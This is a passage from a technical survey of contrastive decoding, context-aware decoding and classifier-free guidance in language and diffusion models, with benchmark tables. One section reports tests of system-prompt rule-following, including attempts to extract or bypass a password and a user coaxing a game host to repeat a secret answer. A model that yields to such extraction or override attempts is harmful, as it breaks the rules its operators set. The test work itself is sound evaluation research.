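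*LayerCake* (2025) reports better results for another method that contrasts predictions within one network. Across Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, it improved three TruthfulQA scores by an average of 3.7 to 6.4 points over greedy decoding. The idea may therefore still be useful if the contrast is built differently, though these models are also small and no longer new.

Instruction-tuned models pose a further difficulty because they are often confident when they are wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of models, before and after instruction tuning, on about 22,000 factual questions. The tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. Five remedies that leave the weights unchanged, including DoLa, removed at most 8.3% of these errors when required to keep 97% of the correct answers.

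The mask alone would limit any contrastive method here, because once a wrong token has a probability of 0.95, no other token passes the usual cutoff, whatever the baseline.

### Reasoning models

O'Brien and Lewis ran one small test on an instruction-tuned model family, FLAN-T5. Contrasting an 11-billion-parameter expert with an 80-million-parameter baseline raised the GSM8K score from 16.4 to 17.4. They left larger tuned models to future work.

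A good baseline may be harder to find among current reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *LightReasoner* (2025), which uses the contrast for training instead of generation, notes that contrastive decoding needs a large gap in ability between the two models. But small reasoning models have become strong. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B solves 64% of the problems and Qwen3-14B solves 69%. Like the fully trained LLaMA-7B, the smaller model may share too much of the larger one's knowledge to be a good baseline.

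*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a weakened version of the expert as the baseline. This is the same model with its most confidently predicted tokens blanked out of its earlier reasoning. The paper applies the (1+β) formula only where the model's confidence in the next token is low. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

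| Competition | Ordinary sampling | With the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 71.7 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 69.6 | 72.5 |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.6 | 47.9 |

The AIME 2025 figure is probably too favourable, because Tang and colleagues chose their settings on that competition. One of the four settings they tried there gave Qwen3-8B no improvement. The other competitions are a fairer test, but they are small. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the five-point gain on AIME 2024 means 12 more correct attempts out of 240.

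It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the contrast itself. Blanking out the reasoning makes the baseline's predictions flatter, so the subtraction may partly act like a lower temperature. Tang and colleagues compared their method with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but not with greedy decoding, which did best in Bendre and colleagues' caption tests.

*DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) uses a small model to save time rather than to raise accuracy. At each step, Qwen3-0.6B processes the reasoning of Qwen3-32B twice, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The program adds five times the difference between the two sets of logits to the large model's logits. This is the three-model formula of DExperts, with one small model under two prompts in place of the trained helpers.

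Across seven sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming, the method shortened the reasoning by 31%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points from 70.8%, which Luo and Chen treat as unchanged. Most of the reduction came after the correct answer had appeared, when the model would otherwise have kept checking it. On AIME 2025 the reasoning was 29% shorter with no loss of accuracy, while on graduate-level science questions it was 46% shorter and accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

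Asking Qwen3-32B to be brief worked nearly as well. With two other model families, EXAONE and Granite, the contrast removed 25% and 40% of the reasoning on two mathematics competitions, while the instruction removed only 8% and 14%. For the contrast to work, Qwen3-0.6B only has to predict how a brief or a cautious writer would continue, even if it can't solve the problems itself.

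## The same language model without its context as the baseline: faithfulness to documents and prompts

The baseline can also be the expert with part of its input removed, such as a document or an instruction. The formula then amplifies the effect of the removed part on the model's predictions. This needs no extra training or second set of weights, and it helps when the model would otherwise ignore that part of the input. But it also amplifies the influence of a document that is wrong, and in many tests it turns correct answers into incorrect ones.

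### What the document contributes

Shi and colleagues, who introduced context-aware decoding, give the example of a question about how many World Cups Argentina has won. The prompt includes a document listing victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two", which was correct until December 2022.

Here the expert receives the document and the question, and the baseline receives only the question. Both runs use the same network, question and partial answer, so any difference between the logits comes from the document.

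Suppose that without the document the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.90 and "Three" 0.10, and that with the document it gives them 0.55 and 0.45 (made-up numbers). "Two" is still more likely, but the document has made "Three" 4.5 times as likely as it was. At β = 1, the combined probability of "Three" is 0.86.

The logarithm of that 4.5 is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the document and the token. PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

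PMI = log [P(document and token) ÷ (P(document) × P(token))]

The probability of both together is P(document) × P(token given document), so P(document) cancels:

PMI = log [P(token given document) ÷ P(token)]

All these probabilities also depend on the question and the answer so far, so the top of the fraction is the expert's probability and the bottom is the baseline's. PMI is therefore the log-ratio, which is 1.5 for "Three" and −0.5 for "Two". PMI is high for any token the document makes more likely, even if it is part of a false statement or merely suits the document's style.

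Jiwei Li and colleagues applied this idea in 2016, before context-aware decoding, using mutual information to make chatbots less dull. A reply such as "I don't know" is fairly likely after almost any message, so a search for the most probable reply finds it too often. They instead scored each reply by its log-probability given the message minus λ times its log-probability without the message. With λ = 0.5, this ranks replies in the same order as the (1+β) combination with β = 1.

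In coherence boosting, which Malkin and colleagues proposed in 2021, the baseline is the same model given only a short stretch of the most recent text. The contrast therefore favours continuations that depend on earlier text.

### Results on documents that contradict the model

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on two datasets in which the prompt conflicts with what a model has memorized. NQ-Swap starts from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google searches with Wikipedia passages that answer them. It replaces the answer in each passage with another name of the same type, and the model has to give the new name. MemoTrap asks the model to end a proverb with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than". In this example, the baseline receives only "Better late than", without the instruction.

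The table shows the percentage of answers that match exactly, with β = 1 for context-aware decoding and greedy decoding in both cases.

| Model | MemoTrap, ordinary | MemoTrap, contrast | NQ-Swap, ordinary | NQ-Swap, contrast | NQ, ordinary | NQ, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 32.5 | 44.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 29.2 | 32.2 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 | 50.6 | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

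LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap nearly quadruples. FLAN-T5 loses three points on the unaltered NQ, and Shi and colleagues note that its instruction tuning included that dataset. Across OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gains on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap grow with model size, perhaps because larger models have more memorised knowledge to rely on.

Shi and colleagues used β = 0.5 for news summaries. On short BBC summaries, LLaMA-30B's factual consistency score rose from 47.7 with nucleus sampling to 66.4 with their method. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) compared the same method with greedy decoding, using Llama 3 70B and a different consistency score. The score fell slightly, from 85.3 to 84.3 on the BBC articles and from 91.4 to 91.0 on a second news collection. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from the weaker baseline, although the newer model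 may also have had less room to improve.

Meeting transcripts were an exception. When Wang and colleagues asked for summaries of particular topics, the contrast raised consistency from 76.7 to 83.9, and from 61.2 to 73.6 for topics marginal to the meeting.

### When the document is wrong, or the model already agrees with it

A model scores well on NQ-Swap by repeating false statements from its documents. This tests whether the model reads them, but a real search may return a mistaken page. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models separately on correct and altered documents, after first asking the questions without a document to find out what each model knew. The table shows exact-match scores, first for greedy decoding and then for context-aware decoding at β = 1.

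| Model | Model wrong, document right | Model right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 → 21.8 | 4.5 → 0.8 | 64.8 → 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 → 70.5 | 5.3 → 0.3 | 82.8 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 25.8 | 1.0 → 0.3 | 86.0 → 36.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 → 66.0 | 1.8 → 0.5 | 93.8 → 72.5 |

When the document is wrong, greedy decoding already follows it almost every time, so the contrast can add few new errors. With a document naming Lyon as the capital of France, all four models answered "Lyon", although they answered "Paris" without it. The contrast can't correct this answer, because the log-odds between the two cities are linear in β. They favour "Paris" at β = −1 (the baseline alone) and "Lyon" at β = 0, so any positive β favours "Lyon" even more.

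If the document already makes the right answer the most probable, greedy decoding will find it without the contrast. A positive β helps only when the document raises the right answer's probability but not quite enough to put it first, as in the World Cup example. NQ-Swap contains many such cases for older models.

The largest losses in the table occur where the document is right, and Jiang and colleagues trace them to what happens around the answer:

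- Llama 3 8B kept writing. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it copied a whole sentence about Sudan from the document, which doesn't count as an exact match.
- Qwen2.5-7B stopped early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander".
- Mistral 7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate.

Some of these losses come from format rather than knowledge. Mistral's underscores look like the absurd tokens that a plausibility mask removes, but context-aware decoding has no mask. A mask wouldn't reliably prevent the other two problems, since the expert may assign fairly high probability to both continuing and stopping.

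A model's predictions shift with almost any added text, even an irrelevant document that should in theory leave the output unchanged. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* that methods of this kind are vulnerable when a search returns noisy passages.

### Setting the strength at each token

Wang and colleagues' method, AdaCAD, makes the contrast weak where the two runs agree and stronger where they disagree. At each token, it sets β to the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the expert's distribution p and the baseline's distribution q:

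β = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) ÷ 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 2. Comparing both distributions with their average m keeps the result between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (no tokens in common). The operator doesn't have to choose a strength.

The table applies this to the World Cup question and to a second case in which an older document agrees with the model that the answer is "Two". In the second case, the document's prose has also made it more likely that the answer will begin with "They". (The numbers are made up, and the calculation treats all remaining tokens as one.)

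| Case | Token | Without document | With document | β = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document disagrees, JSD = 0.12 | *Two* | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| | *Three* | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Document agrees, JSD = 0.05 | *Two* | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| | *They* | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| | Others | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With β fixed at 1, the contrast corrects the first answer and disrupts the second. AdaCAD narrowly corrects the first and barely changes the second.

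Wang and colleagues measured this difference in real models by comparing the order of the top 20 tokens before and after each adjustment. They used a rank correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. For context-aware decoding, the correlation was 0.56 on NQ-Swap and 0.57 on passages rewritten to agree with the model, so it reordered the tokens about as much when there was no conflict. For AdaCAD, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.94.

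The next table gives their accuracy results for Llama 3 70B, again with β = 1 for context-aware decoding. TabMWP consists of mathematics questions about tables.

| Questions | Greedy | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 55.7 | 81.3 | 70.1 |
| NQ | 44.1 | 34.1 | 45.4 |
| TriviaQA | 90.2 | 54.6 | 88.8 |
| PopQA | 86.1 | 75.2 | 85.7 |
| HotpotQA | 56.1 | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| TabMWP | 66.7 | 48.6 | 67.1 |

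AdaCAD averages 2.2 points above greedy decoding, but all of that gain comes from NQ-Swap. On the other five sets, greedy decoding averages 68.6 and AdaCAD 68.4. AdaCAD therefore avoids most of the damage that a fixed strength causes, but it gains less on conflicting documents and doesn't improve ordinary question answering.

Fixing β at 1 also puts context-aware decoding at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues tuned β separately for each of those five sets with Llama 3 8B and chose 0.25 or 0.5. With these values, context-aware decoding averaged 59.2, compared with 62.6 for AdaCAD and 62.9 for greedy decoding.

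For summaries, AdaCAD keeps β at 0.3 or above because the model's predictions with and without the document differ little over the first few tokens of a long text. With Llama 3 70B, it scored highest for consistency on all three summary collections, including 85.1 on the meeting transcripts.

Jiang and colleagues had less success with AdaCAD. For three of their four models, it scored two to three and a half points below greedy decoding on average. Their greedy decoding scores were also quite different from Wang and colleagues', so the prompts or the rules for extracting answers probably matter a great deal.

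JSD measures how much the two runs disagree, but not which of them is right. Jiang and colleagues' own method therefore also chooses the sign of β. It sets β to the JSD if the model's top probability is higher with the document than without it, and otherwise to minus the JSD, which moves the output back towards the model's memory. When the document was wrong and the model had known the answer, this method raised exact-match scores from 1–5 to 16–33.

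They describe this gain as having no loss elsewhere, but three of the four models lost two to four points when only the document was right. On ordinary NQ, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.4 to 48.4. A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to truth because a false document can make the model very confident.

Two other methods also estimate the conflict first. *CoCoA* (2025) adjusts the strength using both the model's confidence and the disagreement between the runs, though in Jiang and colleagues' tests it did worse than AdaCAD on average for every model. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts conflicts from the model's attention to the document and uses plain greedy decoding when it predicts none.

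### An irrelevant passage as the baseline

Removing the document takes away its facts, but it also shortens the prompt and leaves the model without a passage whose style it might copy. If the baseline has an irrelevant passage instead, more of the effects of length and style should cancel in the subtraction, much as the non-toxic helper in DExperts cancels the style of online comments.

Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, chose irrelevant passages mainly to provoke wrong answers that the formula could then subtract. In their example, the supplied passage points to "Nanjing", but the model's memory favours "Taipei". With an irrelevant passage, the model falls back on "Taipei", and subtracting that run lowers its score. Their formula combines three runs:

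combined logit = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the question alone, z⁺ from the question with the relevant passage, and z⁻ from the question with the irrelevant one. At α = 1, the formula equals z⁺ + (z − z⁻), which is the ordinary prediction with the relevant passage, corrected for the effect of adding an irrelevant one. This is a much gentler change than amplifying everything the relevant passage contributes.

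Zhao and colleagues also tried an adaptive α. If the model is at least as confident with the relevant passage as without a passage, α is its top probability with that passage. Otherwise, α is 1 minus its top probability without a passage. The table shows exact-match scores for Llama 2 70B.

| Method | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no passage | 37.9 | 79.7 | 41.0 |
| Greedy, relevant passage | 56.1 | 76.1 | 42.7 |
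| Context-aware decoding, β = 0.5 | 47.5 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Irrelevant passage, α = 1 | 58.9 | 78.4 | 42.6 |
| Irrelevant passage, adaptive α | 55.2 | 81.7 | 44.3 |

The adaptive version does best on TriviaQA, where the model answers more accurately from memory than with the passage, because the formula starts from the model's memory and α can be small. Neither version beats greedy decoding on all three sets. Zhao and colleagues call their method superior on all three because they use whichever version did better on each.

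### Tests on newer models

Lee, Lee and colleagues compared these methods in *Accept or Repair* (2026) on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and four Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They chose the strengths on separate questions. The altered passages come from NQ-Swap and from a multiple-choice test whose passages support a false answer. The last column gives the number of tokens each method processes, relative to sampling.

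| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to answer only from the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| That instruction with context-aware decoding | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Random passage as the baseline | 66.1 | 74.4 | 2.00 |
| Baseline told to ignore the passage | 66.0 | 74.7 | 2.01 |
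| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Context-aware decoding gains 7.8 points on altered passages and loses 2.1 on ordinary ones. The two baselines that still contain a passage keep about three-quarters of the gain with almost no loss, which fits the idea that they cancel more of the side effects. They take more compute because the model has to process a second passage.

Accept-or-Repair, Lee and colleagues' method, first samples an ordinary answer and keeps it if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements using a contrast. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding turned 12.2% of correct first answers into wrong ones, whereas Accept-or-Repair changed only 4 of 24,639.

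Much of the improvement comes from checking the answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced the contrastive attempts with ordinary samples, the method kept roughly half of its average gain over plain sampling. The check suits short answers copied from a passage, and it can't detect whether the passage itself is false.

Retraining a model, where possible, may work better than contrasting its predictions with and without the context. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to use only the claims supplied in its prompt, and compared it with the original model under context-aware decoding. On ambiguous questions with retrieved passages, context-aware decoding raised the original model's score from 52.5 to 56.2, while training raised it to 61.5.

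In a second task, the models listed people born in a given place, using claims that a larger model had checked. Factual precision was 65.9 without the contrast and 63.6 with it, a difference within the margin of error. The trained model reached 86.0.

### Guidance by prompt

The baseline can also omit almost the whole prompt. In Sanchez and colleagues' version of classifier-free guidance, it receives only the prompt's last token and the text generated so far. Their usual setting, γ = 1.5, corresponds to β = 0.5. The table gives accuracy without and with guidance.

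| Test | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 41.5 → 43.9 | 55.6 → 59.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| TriviaQA | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

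Results improve most on LAMBADA, probably because its passages are chosen so that the last word depends on the wider context. Recall of facts gets worse, as it did when the baseline was a small model.

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that guidance makes a model perform about as well as one twice its size, which takes a similar amount of compute to run. They found no significant difference between the two options on five of nine tests, and each option did better on two of the other four. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two perform equally.

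Stronger guidance can lower accuracy. On a set of 164 programming problems, a 350-million-parameter model solved 11.0% on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. Given 100 attempts, it solved 22.0% without guidance but 20.1% at γ = 1.1. Guidance makes the attempts more alike, so the model misses some rare solutions to hard problems. When larger models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, strong guidance still produced answers in the right format, but more of them were wrong.

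### Negative prompts and system prompts

A negative prompt gives the baseline a different instruction instead of none. Sanchez and colleagues did this with system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers usually give a chatbot for the whole conversation. The baseline's standard prompt asked for "an appropriate response", and the expert's prompt was the same except for one change, such as "a sad response". The effects of the shared text almost entirely cancel, so the formula mainly amplifies the sadness.

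They tested this on GPT4All, an early open chatbot, with 25 system prompts and 46 user questions. Participants compared guided and unguided answers without knowing which was which. At γ = 3, participants preferred the guided answer 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% of the time for relevance to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at γ = 4. The study collected 611 votes across six guidance strengths, about 100 for each, so the 75% has a margin of error of about eight points.

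Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance on system prompts that contain strict rules, taken partly from real chatbots. The baseline usually had no system prompt. They also added a plausibility mask with a threshold of 0.1. The table shows the percentage of tests that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed before and after extra training on examples of good and bad rule-following.

| Test | Original, γ = 1 | Original, γ = 1.5 | Original, γ = 2 | Trained, γ = 1 | Trained, γ = 1.5 |
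|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that fit or conflict with the rules | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Long distractions from unrelated tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Attempts to extract or bypass a password | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Precise formatting instructions | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

Guidance helps the original model most when it has drifted from its instructions over a long conversation. The method should suit this situation because the system prompt still affects the predictions, but too weakly. Guidance adds almost nothing after the extra training, which by itself improves every score more than guidance does.

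In another test, Mu and colleagues removed only part of the system prompt from the baseline. The model hosts a guessing game in which the answer is "submarine", with a rule against repeating the answer. A user says it's fine to print the answer again. Removing the whole system prompt would also amplify "submarine", since the baseline's prompt wouldn't contain the answer, so they kept the description of the game and removed only the rules. The best score on this test was still only 64.0, compared with 62.3 without guidance.

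### A distorted image as the baseline

Visual contrastive decoding applies the same idea to models that take both images and text, by giving the baseline a noisy copy of the image. The noise makes the baseline rely more on what such pictures usually contain. For example, given a noisy photograph of a dining table, it may predict a fork whether or not one is there. Subtracting the baseline's predictions should give more weight to what is visible in the image.

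Yin and colleagues' 2025 critique attributes the reported gains to a general shift towards one answer as well as to the plausibility mask. The usual test asks equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, and some models answer "No" too often, so a shift towards "Yes" can raise their scores.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 "Yes" questions and 48 of 50 "No" questions right, or 88% overall. A method that makes "Yes" more likely for every question might correct five answers and spoil one, raising accuracy to 92% without using the image any better. Yin and colleagues obtained comparable gains from crude adjustments that simply favoured one answer. On a test where a model already says "Yes" too often, the same shift would lower its accuracy.

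## Classifier-free guidance in diffusion models

Most image generators use the (1+β) formula, usually by running one network with and without the user's prompt or a class label. This makes the pictures sharper and a better match for the prompt, but also less varied and, at high strengths, unnaturally coloured. Some of the sharpening occurs because the baseline is a worse model, as in contrastive decoding, and has little to do with the prompt.

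### Generating a picture from noise

A diffusion model learns from pictures with random noise mixed in:

noisy picture = a × clean picture + σ × noise

As the noise level rises, a falls from 1 to 0 and σ rises from 0 to 1, until only noise is left. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise. Maleki and Pourmoazemi explain in *Diffusion Models* (2025) that generation reverses the noising process. The program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, usually over dozens of steps. The picture's general layout appears first and the details later.

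For example, a pixel's brightness might run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If a is 0.8, σ is 0.6, the noisy brightness is 0.78 and the network predicts noise of 0.5, its estimate of the clean brightness is (0.78 − 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 0.8 = 0.6.

The predicted noise also shows how to make the picture more probable. Pixel values are continuous, so a picture has a probability density instead of a probability. The score is the gradient of the log-density: for each pixel, it gives the rate at which the log-density rises as that pixel gets brighter. Fu and Wang (2026), in *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, derive the link between the two:

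score = −predicted noise ÷ σ

This is exact only for a perfect network. In the example, the score is about −0.83, so a slightly darker pixel would be more probable.

### Why scores combine like logits

In text, the formula turns the expert's probability p and the baseline's probability q into p × (p/q)^β ÷ Z. Now let p and q be densities of noisy pictures. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives:

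combined score = (1 + β) × expert score − β × baseline score

Z drops out because it is the same for every picture, so its gradient is zero. Multiplying both sides by −σ gives the same formula for the predicted noise.

Suppose the pixel belongs to a picture labelled "night sky". The network predicts noise of 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it, so its estimates of the clean brightness are 0.6 and 0.75. At β = 1 the combined noise is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.45. The label lowers the estimate by 0.15, and guidance lowers it by another 0.15.

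Many recent models predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which the picture should change, instead of the noise. For a given noisy picture, the velocity is one constant times the predicted noise plus another constant times the picture. The weights 1 + β and −β sum to 1, so combining two velocities leaves the picture term unchanged, and the same formula works for velocities. *CFG-Ctrl* (2026) gives the formula in this form.

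### Replacing the classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021. They wanted an equivalent of low-temperature sampling, because the obvious methods, such as scaling up the scores, produced blurry pictures. Their method trains a separate classifier to recognise noisy pictures and then follows its gradient:

guided score = score with the label + w × gradient of log P(label | noisy picture)

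Ho and Salimans wanted to remove the classifier for two reasons. It complicates training, since an ordinary classifier isn't trained on very noisy pictures. Following its gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a picture until a classifier gives the desired answer. Since the usual quality scores for generated pictures also rely on a classifier, guidance with a classifier might have improved the scores without improving the pictures.

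Bayes' rule provides a substitute:

P(label | picture) = p(picture | label) × P(label) ÷ p(picture)

P(label) doesn't depend on the picture, so it vanishes from the gradient:

gradient of log P(label | picture) = score with the label − score without it

Substituting this into classifier guidance gives (1 + w) times the score with the label minus w times the score without it, so w corresponds to β.

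One network can supply both scores. During training, the program replaces the label with a "no label" marker for a random share of the pictures. Ho and Salimans found that shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well and 50% worked worse, so the network needs only a little practice without labels. Each step of generation then looks like this:

1. The network predicts the noise twice, with the label and with the marker.
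2. The program combines the two predictions, using weights of 1 + w and −w.
3. It uses the result to estimate the clean picture.
4. It moves to a slightly less noisy picture based on that estimate.

The derivation assumes exact scores, and Ho and Salimans warn that learned ones may not correspond to any classifier. If a vector field is the gradient of a function, the function's rises and falls around any closed loop must cancel. The difference between two of a neural network's predictions need not have this property, so it may not be the gradient of any classifier's log-probability. Bayes' rule therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, and the evidence for it is experimental. Ho and Salimans also see an advantage in this, because a method that doesn't follow a classifier's gradient isn't a gradient-based attack on one.

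The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) reports that classifier-free guidance produces clearly better pictures in practice. A classifier can ignore most of a picture and still get the label right, whereas a model of the whole picture has to account for all of it. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion models all use classifier-free guidance.

### What the strength does to quality and variety

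Ho and Salimans tested strengths from 0 to 4 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, generating 50,000 pictures at each setting. They used two measures, both based on a network trained to classify photographs:

- The Inception score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the set covers many classes. It doesn't compare the pictures with real ones or check for variety within a class.
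- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the classifier's internal features for generated and real pictures, using their averages and how they vary together. Lower is better, and both poor quality and missing variety raise it.

The table shows results for the 64×64-pixel model trained with 10% of labels removed, and for the 128×128 model using 256 steps.

| w (= β) | FID, 64×64 | Inception score, 64×64 | FID, 128×128 | Inception score, 128×128 |
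|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 1 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 2 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 4 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

FID is best with very weak guidance, while the Inception score keeps rising as guidance gets stronger. Part of that rise is expected because guidance makes images easier to classify, which is one of the things the Inception score measures.

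At 128×128, classifier-free guidance reached a better FID than classifier guidance with about the same number of sampling steps (2.43 against 2.97). But each of its steps needs two passes through the large network. With 128 steps, which makes the total computation similar, its best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than classifier guidance.

People who generate pictures from text often use guidance much stronger than the level that gives the best FID, with β above 10 in some cases. They judge one picture at a time, so they may not notice that the other possible pictures look much the same. Ho and Salimans point out that this loss of variety could be harmful when some groups are already rare in the data.

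### Lost variety, and guidance at only some noise levels

A diffusion model updates the whole image at every step, whereas a language model can't revise a token once it has generated it. Different steps determine different aspects of the image, so the best guidance strength may change during sampling.

*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) found that guidance is harmful in the early, noisiest steps, because the layout is still open and strong guidance pushes every picture towards a few "template images" for the prompt. Guidance makes the details crisper in the middle steps and has very little effect in the last steps.

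They demonstrated the harm guidance does early in sampling with a one-dimensional example in which the values for a label fall into two separate groups. With β = 5 at every noise level, the samples almost entirely missed one group. Turning guidance off at high noise levels restored the missing group. The example uses perfect predictions, so the loss is caused by guidance rather than a badly trained network.

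Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a more general case exactly in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They described the pictures for one label as several bell-shaped clusters around a common centre, and the unconditional model as a single bell curve at that centre, no wider than one of the clusters. Guidance then multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by 1 + β, which exaggerates its features, and concentrates the results around the picture the model would generate if the starting noise were zero everywhere. They proved that this concentration has a limit, and found both effects in large image models.

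Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set β to 0 outside a middle range of noise levels. On 512×512 ImageNet pictures, this improved the best FID for the large model EDM2-XXL from 1.81 to 1.40, with guidance at only 6 of the 32 steps. Most of the gain came from greater variety. Fading the guidance in and out worked no better than switching it on and off.

Applying guidance at only some of the steps also saves time. With Stable Diffusion XL, using guidance at half of the 32 steps saved about a quarter of the passes through the network and made generation over 20% faster. The range of steps was chosen by looking at the pictures, so the evidence for text prompts is weaker than for ImageNet.

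### A weaker version of the same model

Guidance also removes malformed pictures, which a stronger push towards the label doesn't fully explain. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the poorer quality of the baseline, the prediction made without a label, in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*. Predicting without a label is harder, and the network gets little training on it. The small EDM2-S model has an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without.

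Training heavily penalises a model for assigning very low probability density to a real picture. A model with limited capacity therefore spreads its density too widely, covering some unrealistic pictures, and a weaker model spreads it even more widely. The ratio of the stronger model's density to the weaker model's is highest near real pictures, so amplifying this ratio pulls the output towards them.

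If that is right, the baseline doesn't have to lack the label. Karras and colleagues use a smaller, less trained version of the expert as the baseline and give it the same label. They call this method autoguidance and mention that it resembles contrastive decoding. The table shows the best FID for each method on 512×512 ImageNet images, with β in brackets.

| Method | EDM2-S | EDM2-XXL |
|---|---|---|
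| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 (0.4) | 1.81 (0.2) |
| The same, at middle noise levels only | 1.68 (1.1) | 1.40 (1.0) |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 (1.1) | 1.25 (1.05) |

For EDM2-S, the baseline was one size smaller and had a sixteenth of the training. Reducing only the baseline's training gave an FID of 1.51, and reducing only its size gave 2.13. O'Brien and Lewis found a similar result with LLaMA, where an early checkpoint made a better baseline than a fully trained model of the same size.

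The baseline's errors also have to resemble the expert's. Karras and colleagues tested this by damaging a good model, randomly switching off 5% of the internal signals in the expert and 10% in the baseline (dropout). This raised their FIDs to 4.98 and 15.00, but the combination scored 2.55, as good as the undamaged model. Adding extra noise to both models' inputs gave much the same result. When one model had dropout and the other had extra noise, guidance didn't help at any strength.

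Autoguidance also works when the model generates images without class labels, lowering the FID of EDM2-S from 11.67 to 3.86. Training the extra baseline added only 3.6% to the compute used to train EDM2-S. The main obstacle to using autoguidance is that developers of large image generators rarely publish small, early versions of their models.

*In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes making the baseline from the expert itself by turning on dropout during generation. This needs no second model, but Karras and colleagues found that damaging a normal expert didn't produce a useful baseline, because dropout doesn't cause the same faults that a real model has.

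### Oversaturated colours

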